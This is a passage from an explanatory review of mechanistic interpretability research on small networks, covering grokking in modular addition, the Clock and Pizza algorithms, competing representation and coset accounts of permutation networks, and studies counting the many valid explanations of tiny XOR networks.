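For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of at most two of them, explained over 85% of the variance in activation. Two of the four attention heads also perform part of the multiplication. Each head multiplies what it copies from a token by that token's share of attention, and in these two heads both factors are waves of the same frequency, 35 in one head and 52 in the other. The remaining two heads copy nearly the same thing with attention shares that sum to one, so together they amplify the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this makes up for weight decay, which keeps the embeddings small.

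Finally, they changed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the right answer). Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
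| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the others did no harm.

The last two rows of the table are the most persuasive, because they show that the network needs the ten directions and almost nothing else from the MLP. The improvements in the third and fourth rows suggest that the explanation omits mostly noise. They also mean that the formula describes a slightly better network than the real one. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and 79 neurons do not meet the single-frequency standard.

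Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four other seeds. The same algorithm appeared each time, but its three or four key frequencies differed between seeds. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The researchers report that some variation of the algorithm also appeared in every network that generalised after training with weight decay, including networks with two layers or with a modulus of 53 or 109 instead of 113. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same identities in a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, trained to add numbers shown as images.

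### What happened before test accuracy rose

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could measure how much of it had formed at each point in training. They built two of these "progress measures" from the ablations. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the terms that the algorithm uses at the key frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. They also tracked the sum of the squared weights.

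Training split into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss both fell, so the network was fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Training and test loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching to the algorithm even though its accuracy gave no sign of it.
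- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrank sharply, the memorised material disappeared, and test loss suddenly dropped.

Test accuracy therefore jumped after the network had built the algorithm. Before the jump, remaining memorisation caused errors on new pairs.

Later work supports this gradual picture but divides training into different phases. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks without attention on addition modulo 23 and described one phase of memorisation followed by two of generalisation. In the first generalisation phase, the network is still improving its fit while weight decay removes surplus frequencies. In the second, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy towards 100%.

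*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes the stronger claim that grokking only sharpens an algorithm that is already present. Its evidence comes from networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that they never generalised. The researchers extracted the phase of each wave (how far it is shifted) and used the phases to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. The phases must therefore have contained a lot of information about the task. But the researchers supplied the clean waves, so the original networks did not have a working algorithm in the ordinary sense.

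Weight decay matters here because the architecture and the training set allow at least two solutions, and the training recipe determines which one remains. A lookup table for the 30% of pairs in the training set fits those pairs as well as the general algorithm does, and the network learns something like that table before it generalises. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked, and excluded loss did not rise.

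Nanda and colleagues suggest that the balance depends on how many weights each solution needs. A table needs more weights for every extra pair, whereas the algorithm needs about the same number however many pairs there are. Their other experiments fit this idea. Modulo 53, where there are far fewer pairs to memorise, the network generalised only after they increased weight decay fivefold. Modulo 401, it generalised immediately, as it did modulo 113 when they trained on at least 60% of the pairs.

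Weight decay is not always essential, however. Power and colleagues left it out of their million-step run on division, and the network still generalised. Nanda and colleagues suspect that sudden instabilities during training can take its place.

Calculating the progress measures requires knowing the finished network's key frequencies, which limits their practical use. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures after training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when grokking would happen.

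### Why this network was readable

The input space is finite and small, so Nanda and colleagues could compare the formula with the logits for all 12,769 pairs.

The task also has a known symmetry. Increasing a by one always moves the right answer by one, and after 113 such steps the answer returns to where it began. Steps around a circle work the same way, so rotation is, in hindsight, an obvious candidate for the network's method. Power and colleagues had already seen signs of this when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circular pattern.

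Most important, mathematicians already had the Fourier description of periodic functions, which reduces tables with thousands of entries to a handful of frequencies. Without the right description, the same mechanism could look like noise. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3: the powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. A network could therefore multiply using waves over the exponents, but a researcher who listed its weights in numerical order would see no clear periodicity.

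Few tasks offer all three advantages. The symbolic name task from the previous section has even fewer inputs, but it lacked a comparable formula to test against the weights.

### How the MLP multiplies

The algorithm must multiply cos(w_k a) by cos(w_k b), but a neuron can only add its inputs and apply a ReLU. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products appear in the MLP's output but did not explain how the neurons compute them. The two multiplying heads help only with frequencies 35 and 52, so the MLP must compute the products for the other three.

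One way to multiply by adding is to square a sum, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² contains the product xy. The ReLU is not a square, but it does contain a part that behaves in a similar way:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

Like x², the absolute value |x| is the same for x and −x. He and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the |x| part of the ReLU by replacing the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which change sign when x does. That is no better than guessing among 23 answers.

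Each neuron also produces unwanted terms that depend on the phase of its wave. When the phases are evenly spread, most of these terms cancel across neurons. He and colleagues proved that, in an idealised network that squares its inputs and uses every frequency equally, the only wrong answers with raised scores are 2a and 2b. When a and b differ, each of these two peaks is half as high as the peak at a + b.

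Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, give a more detailed account for networks with ReLUs. They studied one-layer transformers that add modulo 59 and always give half their attention to a and half to b. These networks use a related algorithm, the pizza algorithm, in which the strength of the final wave depends on the difference between a and b.

Averaging two points on a circle gives a point along the line halfway between their directions. The attention layer thus supplies the angle w_k(a + b)/2, and the MLP has to double it. Each neuron adds its own phase φ to this angle, takes the cosine and applies the ReLU. It then affects the logit of answer c in proportion to cos(w_k c + 2φ). With many neurons whose phases are spread around the circle, their total approximates an integral:

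∫ ReLU(cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over one full turn of φ, and each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The identity works because cutting off the negative half of a cosine creates a component at twice its frequency. The output weights, which contain 2φ, pick out that component, and the result is the cosine the algorithm needs.

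The trained weights fit this description closely. In the main network, the phase in the output weights was almost exactly double the phase in the input weights (R² above 0.99). Yip and colleagues also compared the neurons' total with the integral on every input and found a relative error of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

Yip and colleagues also used the explanation to calculate upper limits on the error from the weights, without running the network on all pairs. This is a more demanding test of understanding, because a researcher who had only a list of the MLP's outputs would have to check every input. The limits were loose, between 48% and 70%, but any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the network's behaviour on all inputs. They attribute the looseness to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors offset one another.

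The account fits many networks but not all. Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and Yip and colleagues calculated errors only for these. They treated each frequency in a network as a separate case, and in 82% of the cases they checked, the measured errors were all below 10%. They also found that most neurons carry a weaker wave at double their main frequency. This weaker wave strengthens the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, where the pizza algorithm alone gives the smallest margin.

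Both explanations come from networks without input-dependent attention. They show how a ReLU layer can multiply and make it likely that the original network's MLP does something similar, but they do not trace the calculation through that network's weights.

It is also unclear why training produces waves. Work by He and colleagues explains part of this. A neuron starts with small random amounts of every frequency, and the frequency with the largest initial waves and the best-aligned phases grows fastest until it dominates. This explains why the key frequencies vary with the seed. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out, however, that training need not find waves just because a network can represent addition with them, and tries to derive the waves from the training data without assuming them.

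## Whether many networks trained on one task find the same algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found some version of the rotation algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay. This suggests that networks trained on modular addition learn one algorithm and differ only in the frequencies they use. Other researchers have since trained larger populations of networks on this task and related ones, and they disagree about whether those networks share an algorithm. The disagreement is partly about the networks themselves and partly about what should count as the same algorithm.

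### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. Both kinds learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently. The networks with ordinary attention used the rotation algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock. Those with constant attention used the Pizza, the algorithm whose MLP Yip and colleagues later described as approximating an integral.

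A 12-hour clock face shows the difference. To add 2 and 4, the Clock starts at 2, turns by the angle of 4, and ends at 6 on the rim. The Pizza takes the point halfway between 2 and 4, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction. The midpoint of 8 and 10, whose sum is also 6 modulo 12, lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the answer 6 have midpoints on the line from 3 to 9, and every other answer has its own line. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the circle, and the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

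Computing the sum from the midpoint requires treating a point and its mirror image across the centre alike. An absolute value does this, and two ReLUs can compute it, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If t is the direction of the midpoint, then |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and 2t is the angle of the sum. The Clock has to multiply sines and cosines of the two inputs, and Zhong and colleagues attribute this step to attention.

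The two algorithms produce different logits for an answer c:

- Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour face, this distance is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and zero for 0 and 6. The algorithm cannot distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers such as 0 and 6, 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the centre even though their sums are 6, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get small margins.

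Using several circles together reduces the problem, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embeddings, accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and adding three more, on which the formerly opposite numbers lie close together, raised it to 100%. A Clock network needed only three circles for perfect accuracy.

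Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to sort many networks automatically. One of these, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so both responses are the same and the score is close to 100%. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, and the responses differ.

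Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. The Pizza's extra factor makes the logits for pairs with the same difference similar, so its score is low, typically below 0.4.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
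|---|---|---|
| constant attention (Pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| ordinary attention (Clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports how well each formula fits the logits directly. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The Clock formula fits this well because it shares a factor with the Pizza formula. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have accepted 75% as a rough fit and attributed the rest to noise.

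### Attention strength and width

Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. An attention rate of 0 means constant attention, a rate of 1 means ordinary attention, and values in between give a weighted average of the two. They trained one-layer transformers at random attention rates, with residual streams of 32 to 512 dimensions.

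Networks with high attention rates learned Clocks and those with low rates learned Pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary lay at a higher attention rate in wider networks, so more of them learned the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention, because the MLP works with longer vectors while each share of attention remains a single number. This is plausible, though they did not test it separately. They obtained a Pizza with fully ordinary attention at a width of 1,024, after several tries.

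The premise that training picks among the possible algorithms in a regular way holds far from the boundary, where a given recipe reliably leads to one of the two. Near the boundary, small changes in the recipe are enough to switch the algorithm, even though the task and the accuracy stay the same. Zhong and colleagues also think that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one Clock network, they saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded, so the algorithm found can depend on when training stops.

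The two algorithms do not account for all the networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy passed the test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these to future work.

The share of networks that use an unknown algorithm is uncertain and may not be a majority, because a network that uses only waves can fail the test. The test takes the four directions in which the embeddings vary most and requires them to be, on average, at least 99.5% a single wave. If two circles are equally large, these directions can be mixtures of both, and in that case the network will fail.

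### Two explanations for networks that combine permutations

The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms that researchers found in different networks trained on the same task. In research on permutations, by contrast, two teams trained the same kind of network and explained it differently.

A permutation rearranges a list of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row has the same effect as applying a single one of the 120. These permutations form a group. In a group, any two elements combine into an element of the group, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113. In the permutation task, the network receives two permutations and must output their combination.

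Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that uses representations and would work for any finite group. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For addition modulo 4, the matrices can be rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Rotating by 90 degrees and then by 180 gives 270, just as 1 + 2 = 3. Permutations have several representations. One, called the sign, assigns 1 to permutations that consist of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices for permutations of five objects.

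If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings supply ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The MLP multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The logit of each answer c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab) multiplied by the matrix for the inverse of c.

When c is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. With rotation matrices, the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the algorithm for modular addition is a special case.

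Chughtai and colleagues examined one network in detail. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of terms from the sign and standard representations, and the traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the remaining part of the logits did not change the loss. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is higher than the loss of 4.79 from guessing uniformly among the 120 answers.

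Chughtai and colleagues then checked seven groups in two architectures, with four seeds each, and reported the same algorithm in every case. However, over 50 seeds on permutations of five objects, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. They most often learned the sign and standard representations. The researchers found evidence for what they call weak universality, in which all networks draw on one family of circuits, but against strong universality, in which all networks learn the same circuits.

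In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this setup with 128 networks for permutations of five objects and 100 for permutations of six. They concluded that the networks use cosets.

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element, always on the same side, gives a coset. Take the six orders of three objects. The two that leave object 3 in third place, 123 and 213, form a subgroup. One set of cosets groups the orders by where object 3 is:

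- third place: 123, 213
- second place: 132, 231
- first place: 312, 321

Combining on the other side groups the orders by which object is in third place. A few such facts identify an order completely. For example, if object 3 is first and object 1 is second, the order must be 312.

The coset algorithm collects facts of this kind about the combined permutation. For example, to determine whether object 1 ends up in fifth place, the network must compute where the first permutation puts object 1 and which place the second permutation moves to fifth. Object 1 ends up fifth if these two places match.

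A neuron can test whether the cosets of two permutations match by adding one number for each permutation. In an example from Stander and colleagues, one permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its coset, and the other contributes the opposite number for the matching coset. The sum is zero exactly when the cosets match. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those mismatches. Twenty-five tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

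### What separated the two accounts

Most of the earlier evidence fits both algorithms. Stander and colleagues show that a quantity that depends only on cosets is also concentrated on particular representations, so a network that uses cosets will appear to use representations. They also prove that, for the subgroups in question, the number of cosets that the right answer shares with c correlates with the trace in the third step above. Because the same weights carry both patterns, ablating them hurts the network's performance under either account.

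If the networks use cosets, the input to a neuron should be the same for all permutations in a coset. The representation account does not predict this pattern. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects, and all 1,455 for six, to find the best match for each neuron. Some subgroup accounted for part of the variation in over 99.2% of neurons, and for nearly all the variation in the vast majority. Removing every neuron that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%. Stander and colleagues also found no sign that the embeddings store the matrices, except for the sign representation.

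Their interventions supported the cancellation mechanism. Reversing the sign of both permutations' contributions did not hurt performance, since matching values still cancel, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss, as expected if the network only has to distinguish zero sums from nonzero ones.

Stander and colleagues count the last result against the representation algorithm, but it is weaker evidence than the pattern in the neurons. The modular-addition networks of He and colleagues, which multiply waves, still worked after the same replacement, so a network that multiplied matrices in a similar way might too.

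The two explanations are closer than they first appear. The answers to the 25 questions form a 5 × 5 table, with a 1 wherever a given object ends up in a given place and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the tables of two permutations as matrices gives the table of their combination, so the tables are a representation. Removing the part that is the same for every permutation leaves the standard representation. This would explain how Chughtai and colleagues could recover its matrices from the neurons of a network that tests for cosets.

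Researchers still disagree about whether the network gets from the two inputs to that table by multiplying matrices or by checking whether sums are zero. Méloux and colleagues would count these as rival explanations. The coset account has better evidence for the intermediate steps. But even though the networks had a single hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, a careful team published an explanation that another team rejected. Stander and colleagues themselves stress how hard it is to be confident about a conclusion even in this setting.

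### A single abstract algorithm for modular addition

Cosets cannot explain addition modulo a prime in the same way, because the integers modulo a prime form a group whose only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) loosen the definition of a coset to cover this case, and argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm.

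In addition modulo 6, a neuron can have a wave of frequency 2, which equals 1 at 0 and 3, and −0.5 everywhere else. After the ReLU, the neuron is active only on {0, 3}, which is a coset. In addition modulo 7, a wave of frequency 3 equals 1 at 0, 0.62 at 2 and 5, and is negative elsewhere, so the neuron is active only on {2, 0, 5}. This set is not a coset, but its members are neighbours on the circle for this frequency. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset.

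They compare the whole computation to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder restricts the number to a coset, and only one number belongs to both. In the approximate version, each frequency gives more weight to a set of neighbouring candidates, and the right answer is the one weighted most heavily in every set. Networks can differ in whether their neurons compute these sets with a Clock or a Pizza.

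McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds up m cosines with random frequencies, so that the right answer scores m. Every wrong answer trails by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of 113, six frequencies give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores below the right answer by more than a fifth of the right answer's score. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 raises the number of frequencies only to eleven. When McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs, Clocks and Pizzas on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

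Their other evidence comes from MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, trained under many settings. A single wave described most first-layer neurons well, and replacing the neurons with their fitted waves usually kept accuracy at 100%. Fitting the transformers' later layers also required waves in a + b. For the modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, networks tended to learn frequencies that produce them. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use the ordinary Chinese remainder theorem in such cases, but the networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that matched no exact coset.

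The unification is partly a matter of definition. A wave is positive on a run of neighbours around its own circle, so any neuron whose input is a wave is active on an approximate coset. The substantial finding is that neurons in so many different networks carry waves, and that a few frequencies suffice. This finding also suggests that many of the networks that failed the circularity test of Zhong and colleagues still compute with waves, though confirming this would require both measurements on the same networks.

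Whether these networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how coarsely one describes it. Classifying them by key frequencies separates networks that differ only in their random seed. Classifying them by how they combine a and b divides them into Clocks, Pizzas and hybrids, largely according to the training recipe. Describing them as using waves or approximate cosets puts nearly all of them in one class.

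A researcher can use the coarse description to decide what to look for in a new network, but not to predict which sums will go wrong first if someone damages the network, because only the Pizza algorithm has small margins for nearly opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks for all groups. For permutations they rely on the findings of Stander and colleagues, and they acknowledge not having explored the groups in between.

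### What margin maximisation predicts

One theoretical explanation for why waves keep appearing involves the margin, which is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. A network could widen this gap just by scaling up its weights, so theorists compare margins among networks whose weights have the same overall size.

Andrey Gromov constructed a solution to modular addition for networks with a separate input for each number and one hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs. Each neuron in the solution carries a wave of a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues report that Morwani and colleagues then proved, in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, that this solution has the largest possible margin. For these networks, anything that pushes training towards the maximum margin also pushes it towards waves, which is close to what the premise about training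 requires.

The solution uses every frequency, so only the assignment of frequencies to neurons can vary. The theorem's assumptions do not cover the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, which use a handful of key frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learn all the frequencies, while those with a trainable embedding or another hidden layer learn only a handful. Their formula shows that a handful is enough for a reasonable margin, but they do not know why training stops there when more frequencies would widen the margin. A theorem about the best solution also does not establish how close training gets to it or how long that takes.

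### Solution types in recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network updates the activations of the same neurons at each step, so each state depends on the previous one. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of brain activity, often assuming that every network trained on a task will learn the same solution. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) tested this assumption in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*.

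The simplest network Turner and colleagues studied has two neurons and four weights. It starts in the state (1, 0) and has to be in the state (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 of these networks from random initial weights and found qualitatively different solutions. Some networks settle near the target, some keep circling past it, and some pass through it once and fade to zero. Some of the solutions form a continuous set, where gradually changing the weights leads from one solution to another, while others form separate groups. The initial weights determine which solution a network reaches.

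So even a network with four weights and a single target can have several solutions. However, training constrains the state at only one moment, and the solutions differ most clearly in what the network does afterwards. A task that also specified the later states would exclude some of them.

Turner and colleagues next trained 400 networks, with 20 to 50 neurons, on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and must then wait for the same interval before producing its own pulse. Some networks use a single path through their possible states for both intervals. In these networks, the first pulse starts a countdown from the longest interval, and the second moves the network back to an earlier point on the path. Others use a separate path for each interval and may oscillate while waiting for the second pulse.

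All these networks perform well on the training intervals, but they can behave differently on longer ones. If the second pulse comes too late, a network with a single path finishes its countdown and produces its output before the pulse arrives. To classify the networks, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a graph. Each node is a group of states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures, and the edges show what happens when a pulse arrives or time passes. The 400 networks for each task produced only a few different graphs, four of which were common in the interval task.

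The networks therefore found a limited variety of solutions, which differed in their algorithms as well as their weights. Turner and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on thousands of recurrent networks, which found that the geometry of the activity varied while the underlying computation was largely the same. They attribute the difference to the choice of tasks and to their use of unexpected inputs. Two networks can appear to share a solution if researchers test them only within the range of inputs on which training made them agree.

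Networks trained on the same task can also share some features and differ in others. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. The slowest rhythm had its own population of neurons in every network, but the way the three faster rhythms shared neurons varied between training runs. Training scored only the frequencies in the network's average output, so it did not constrain which neurons produced them.

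### Comparing networks without explaining them first

All these comparisons required researchers to know what they were looking for, whether a Clock, a coset or a kind of graph. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it. They regard two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They define an interpretation at a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition without one leads to absurd results.

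The Congruity method compares two networks by first making variants of each, changing only components that do not matter for the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, ignoring differences that a linear transformation can remove. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time. A score of 1 means the comparison does not distinguish the two networks.

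Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand and produced 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and then check it, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects that different sorting algorithms have more in common with each other than with counting algorithms.

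Sun and Toneva also applied the method to indirect object identification in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found that the families solve the task differently. But the families also differ in their training data, which could make their activations dissimilar even if they use the same algorithm. The method also still depends on some earlier interpretation, because Sun and Toneva had to know which components belonged to the circuit to make the variants.

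Networks trained on modular addition would make a more controlled test. A network that uses the Clock algorithm and one that uses the Pizza algorithm can have the same size, training data and circular embeddings, and differ only in how they combine the two numbers. A low similarity score between them would be hard to explain by anything other than the difference in algorithm.

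## Counting every explanation of a very small network

The studies of modular addition and permutations compared separately trained networks. Méloux and colleagues instead listed every explanation of a single network that meets the field's usual standards of evidence. A complete list is feasible only for very small networks, so they trained multi-layer perceptrons with a few neurons per layer on Boolean functions such as XOR, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1.

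### Two search orders and their tests

Researchers can search for an explanation in two orders, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In the first, they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what algorithm it carries out, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. In the second, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for the parts of the network that perform its steps.

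Where-then-what needs two tests. The first is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole network. For the second, the researcher looks for a consistent mapping, which translates each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that every neuron acts as a logic gate on the neurons before it.

Consistency rules out some mappings for the counting network described earlier. Its neuron h₁ = ReLU(a + b) takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 0 counts as false and anything higher as true, h₁ means "a or b" and h₂ means "a and b". The output is true exactly when h₁ is true and h₂ is false, so this mapping is consistent. If only the value 2 counted as true for h₁, both neurons would mean "a and b". The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) would then have the same translation although the network gives different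 outputs for them, and no logic gate could produce both outputs from it.

Even with a consistent interpretation, we can still choose which end of each neuron's range counts as true. If we count h₁'s zero as true instead, h₁ means "neither input is 1", and the output is true when h₁ and h₂ are both false. The circuit is the same, but its formula uses different gates. For a network with six hidden neurons, there are 64 combinations of these choices.

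What-then-where uses interchange interventions to test a mapping from an algorithm's steps to a network's neurons. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A mapping is perfect if this share is 100%, and minimal if it assigns no unnecessary neurons.

The minimality rule can exclude the most natural answer. In the enlarged counting network, where h₃ duplicates h₂, the equation suggests that the "not both" step happens in the pair. The rule excludes the pair and keeps h₂ alone and h₃ alone as possible locations.

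### The count for XOR

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, each with 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. Starting from algorithms instead of circuits, they tested only two candidates and found 159 perfect minimal mappings.

The network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which to keep. Only 85 of the resulting circuits have zero circuit error. These must overlap a good deal, because there are only 64 ways to choose among six hidden neurons. At least 21 of the 85 therefore use the same neurons as another circuit and differ from it only in their connections.

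The 535.8 interpretations per circuit come from the freedom to decide what each neuron's activations mean. Some may differ only in which value counts as true, as in the example with h₁, and many researchers would call those the same algorithm in different notation.

The 159 mappings differ mostly in where they place an algorithm in the network. Each of the two candidate algorithms has about 80 perfect mappings on average. If we counted all mappings of the same algorithm as one explanation, at most two would remain, but we still wouldn't know which algorithm the network uses. Méloux and colleagues report that several algorithms can align causally with the same network. This is a more serious problem for the method than the number of places where a single algorithm fits.

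### Wider networks, more gates and real images

Méloux and colleagues then varied the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five. The median number of explanations rose steeply under both strategies:

| | Width 2 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| circuit interpretations (where-then-what) | 38 | 910,000 |
| perfect minimal mappings (what-then-where) | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, even at a width of two, which is barely enough to compute XOR. Smaller networks did have far fewer explanations, which supports part of the case for toy models.

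When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to the maximum of four. This contradicts the expectation that a task with a single computation leaves the fewest explanations. A likely reason is that a network of fixed size has fewer spare neurons when it must compute more functions, so fewer of its parts can do the same job. The experiment counted explanations of a given network, so it does not show whether adding gates also reduces the variety of networks that training produces.

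The counts also depend on the amount of noise, so 85 and 535.8 apply to a particular architecture and training setup, not to XOR networks in general.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, so a circuit can compute one of only 16 functions, and an unrelated subgraph might reproduce XOR by chance. Such coincidences are rarer in tasks with more inputs. Méloux and colleagues therefore also checked a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 circuits. The ambiguity is not confined to logic gates, although this count alone does not show how much the circuits overlap or how many algorithms they represent.

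### When different circuits do the same thing

A researcher who counts the same mechanism in different parts of a network as competing explanations will find more ambiguity than one who asks only what the network computes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in five pretrained Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the correct next token is D. The researchers used five sets of tokens, four from frequency bands ranging from rare to common and a control set sampled by frequency. To find circuits, they used an automated search that removes the connections with the least effect on the output. They ran it three times for each set and model, which gave 75 circuits.

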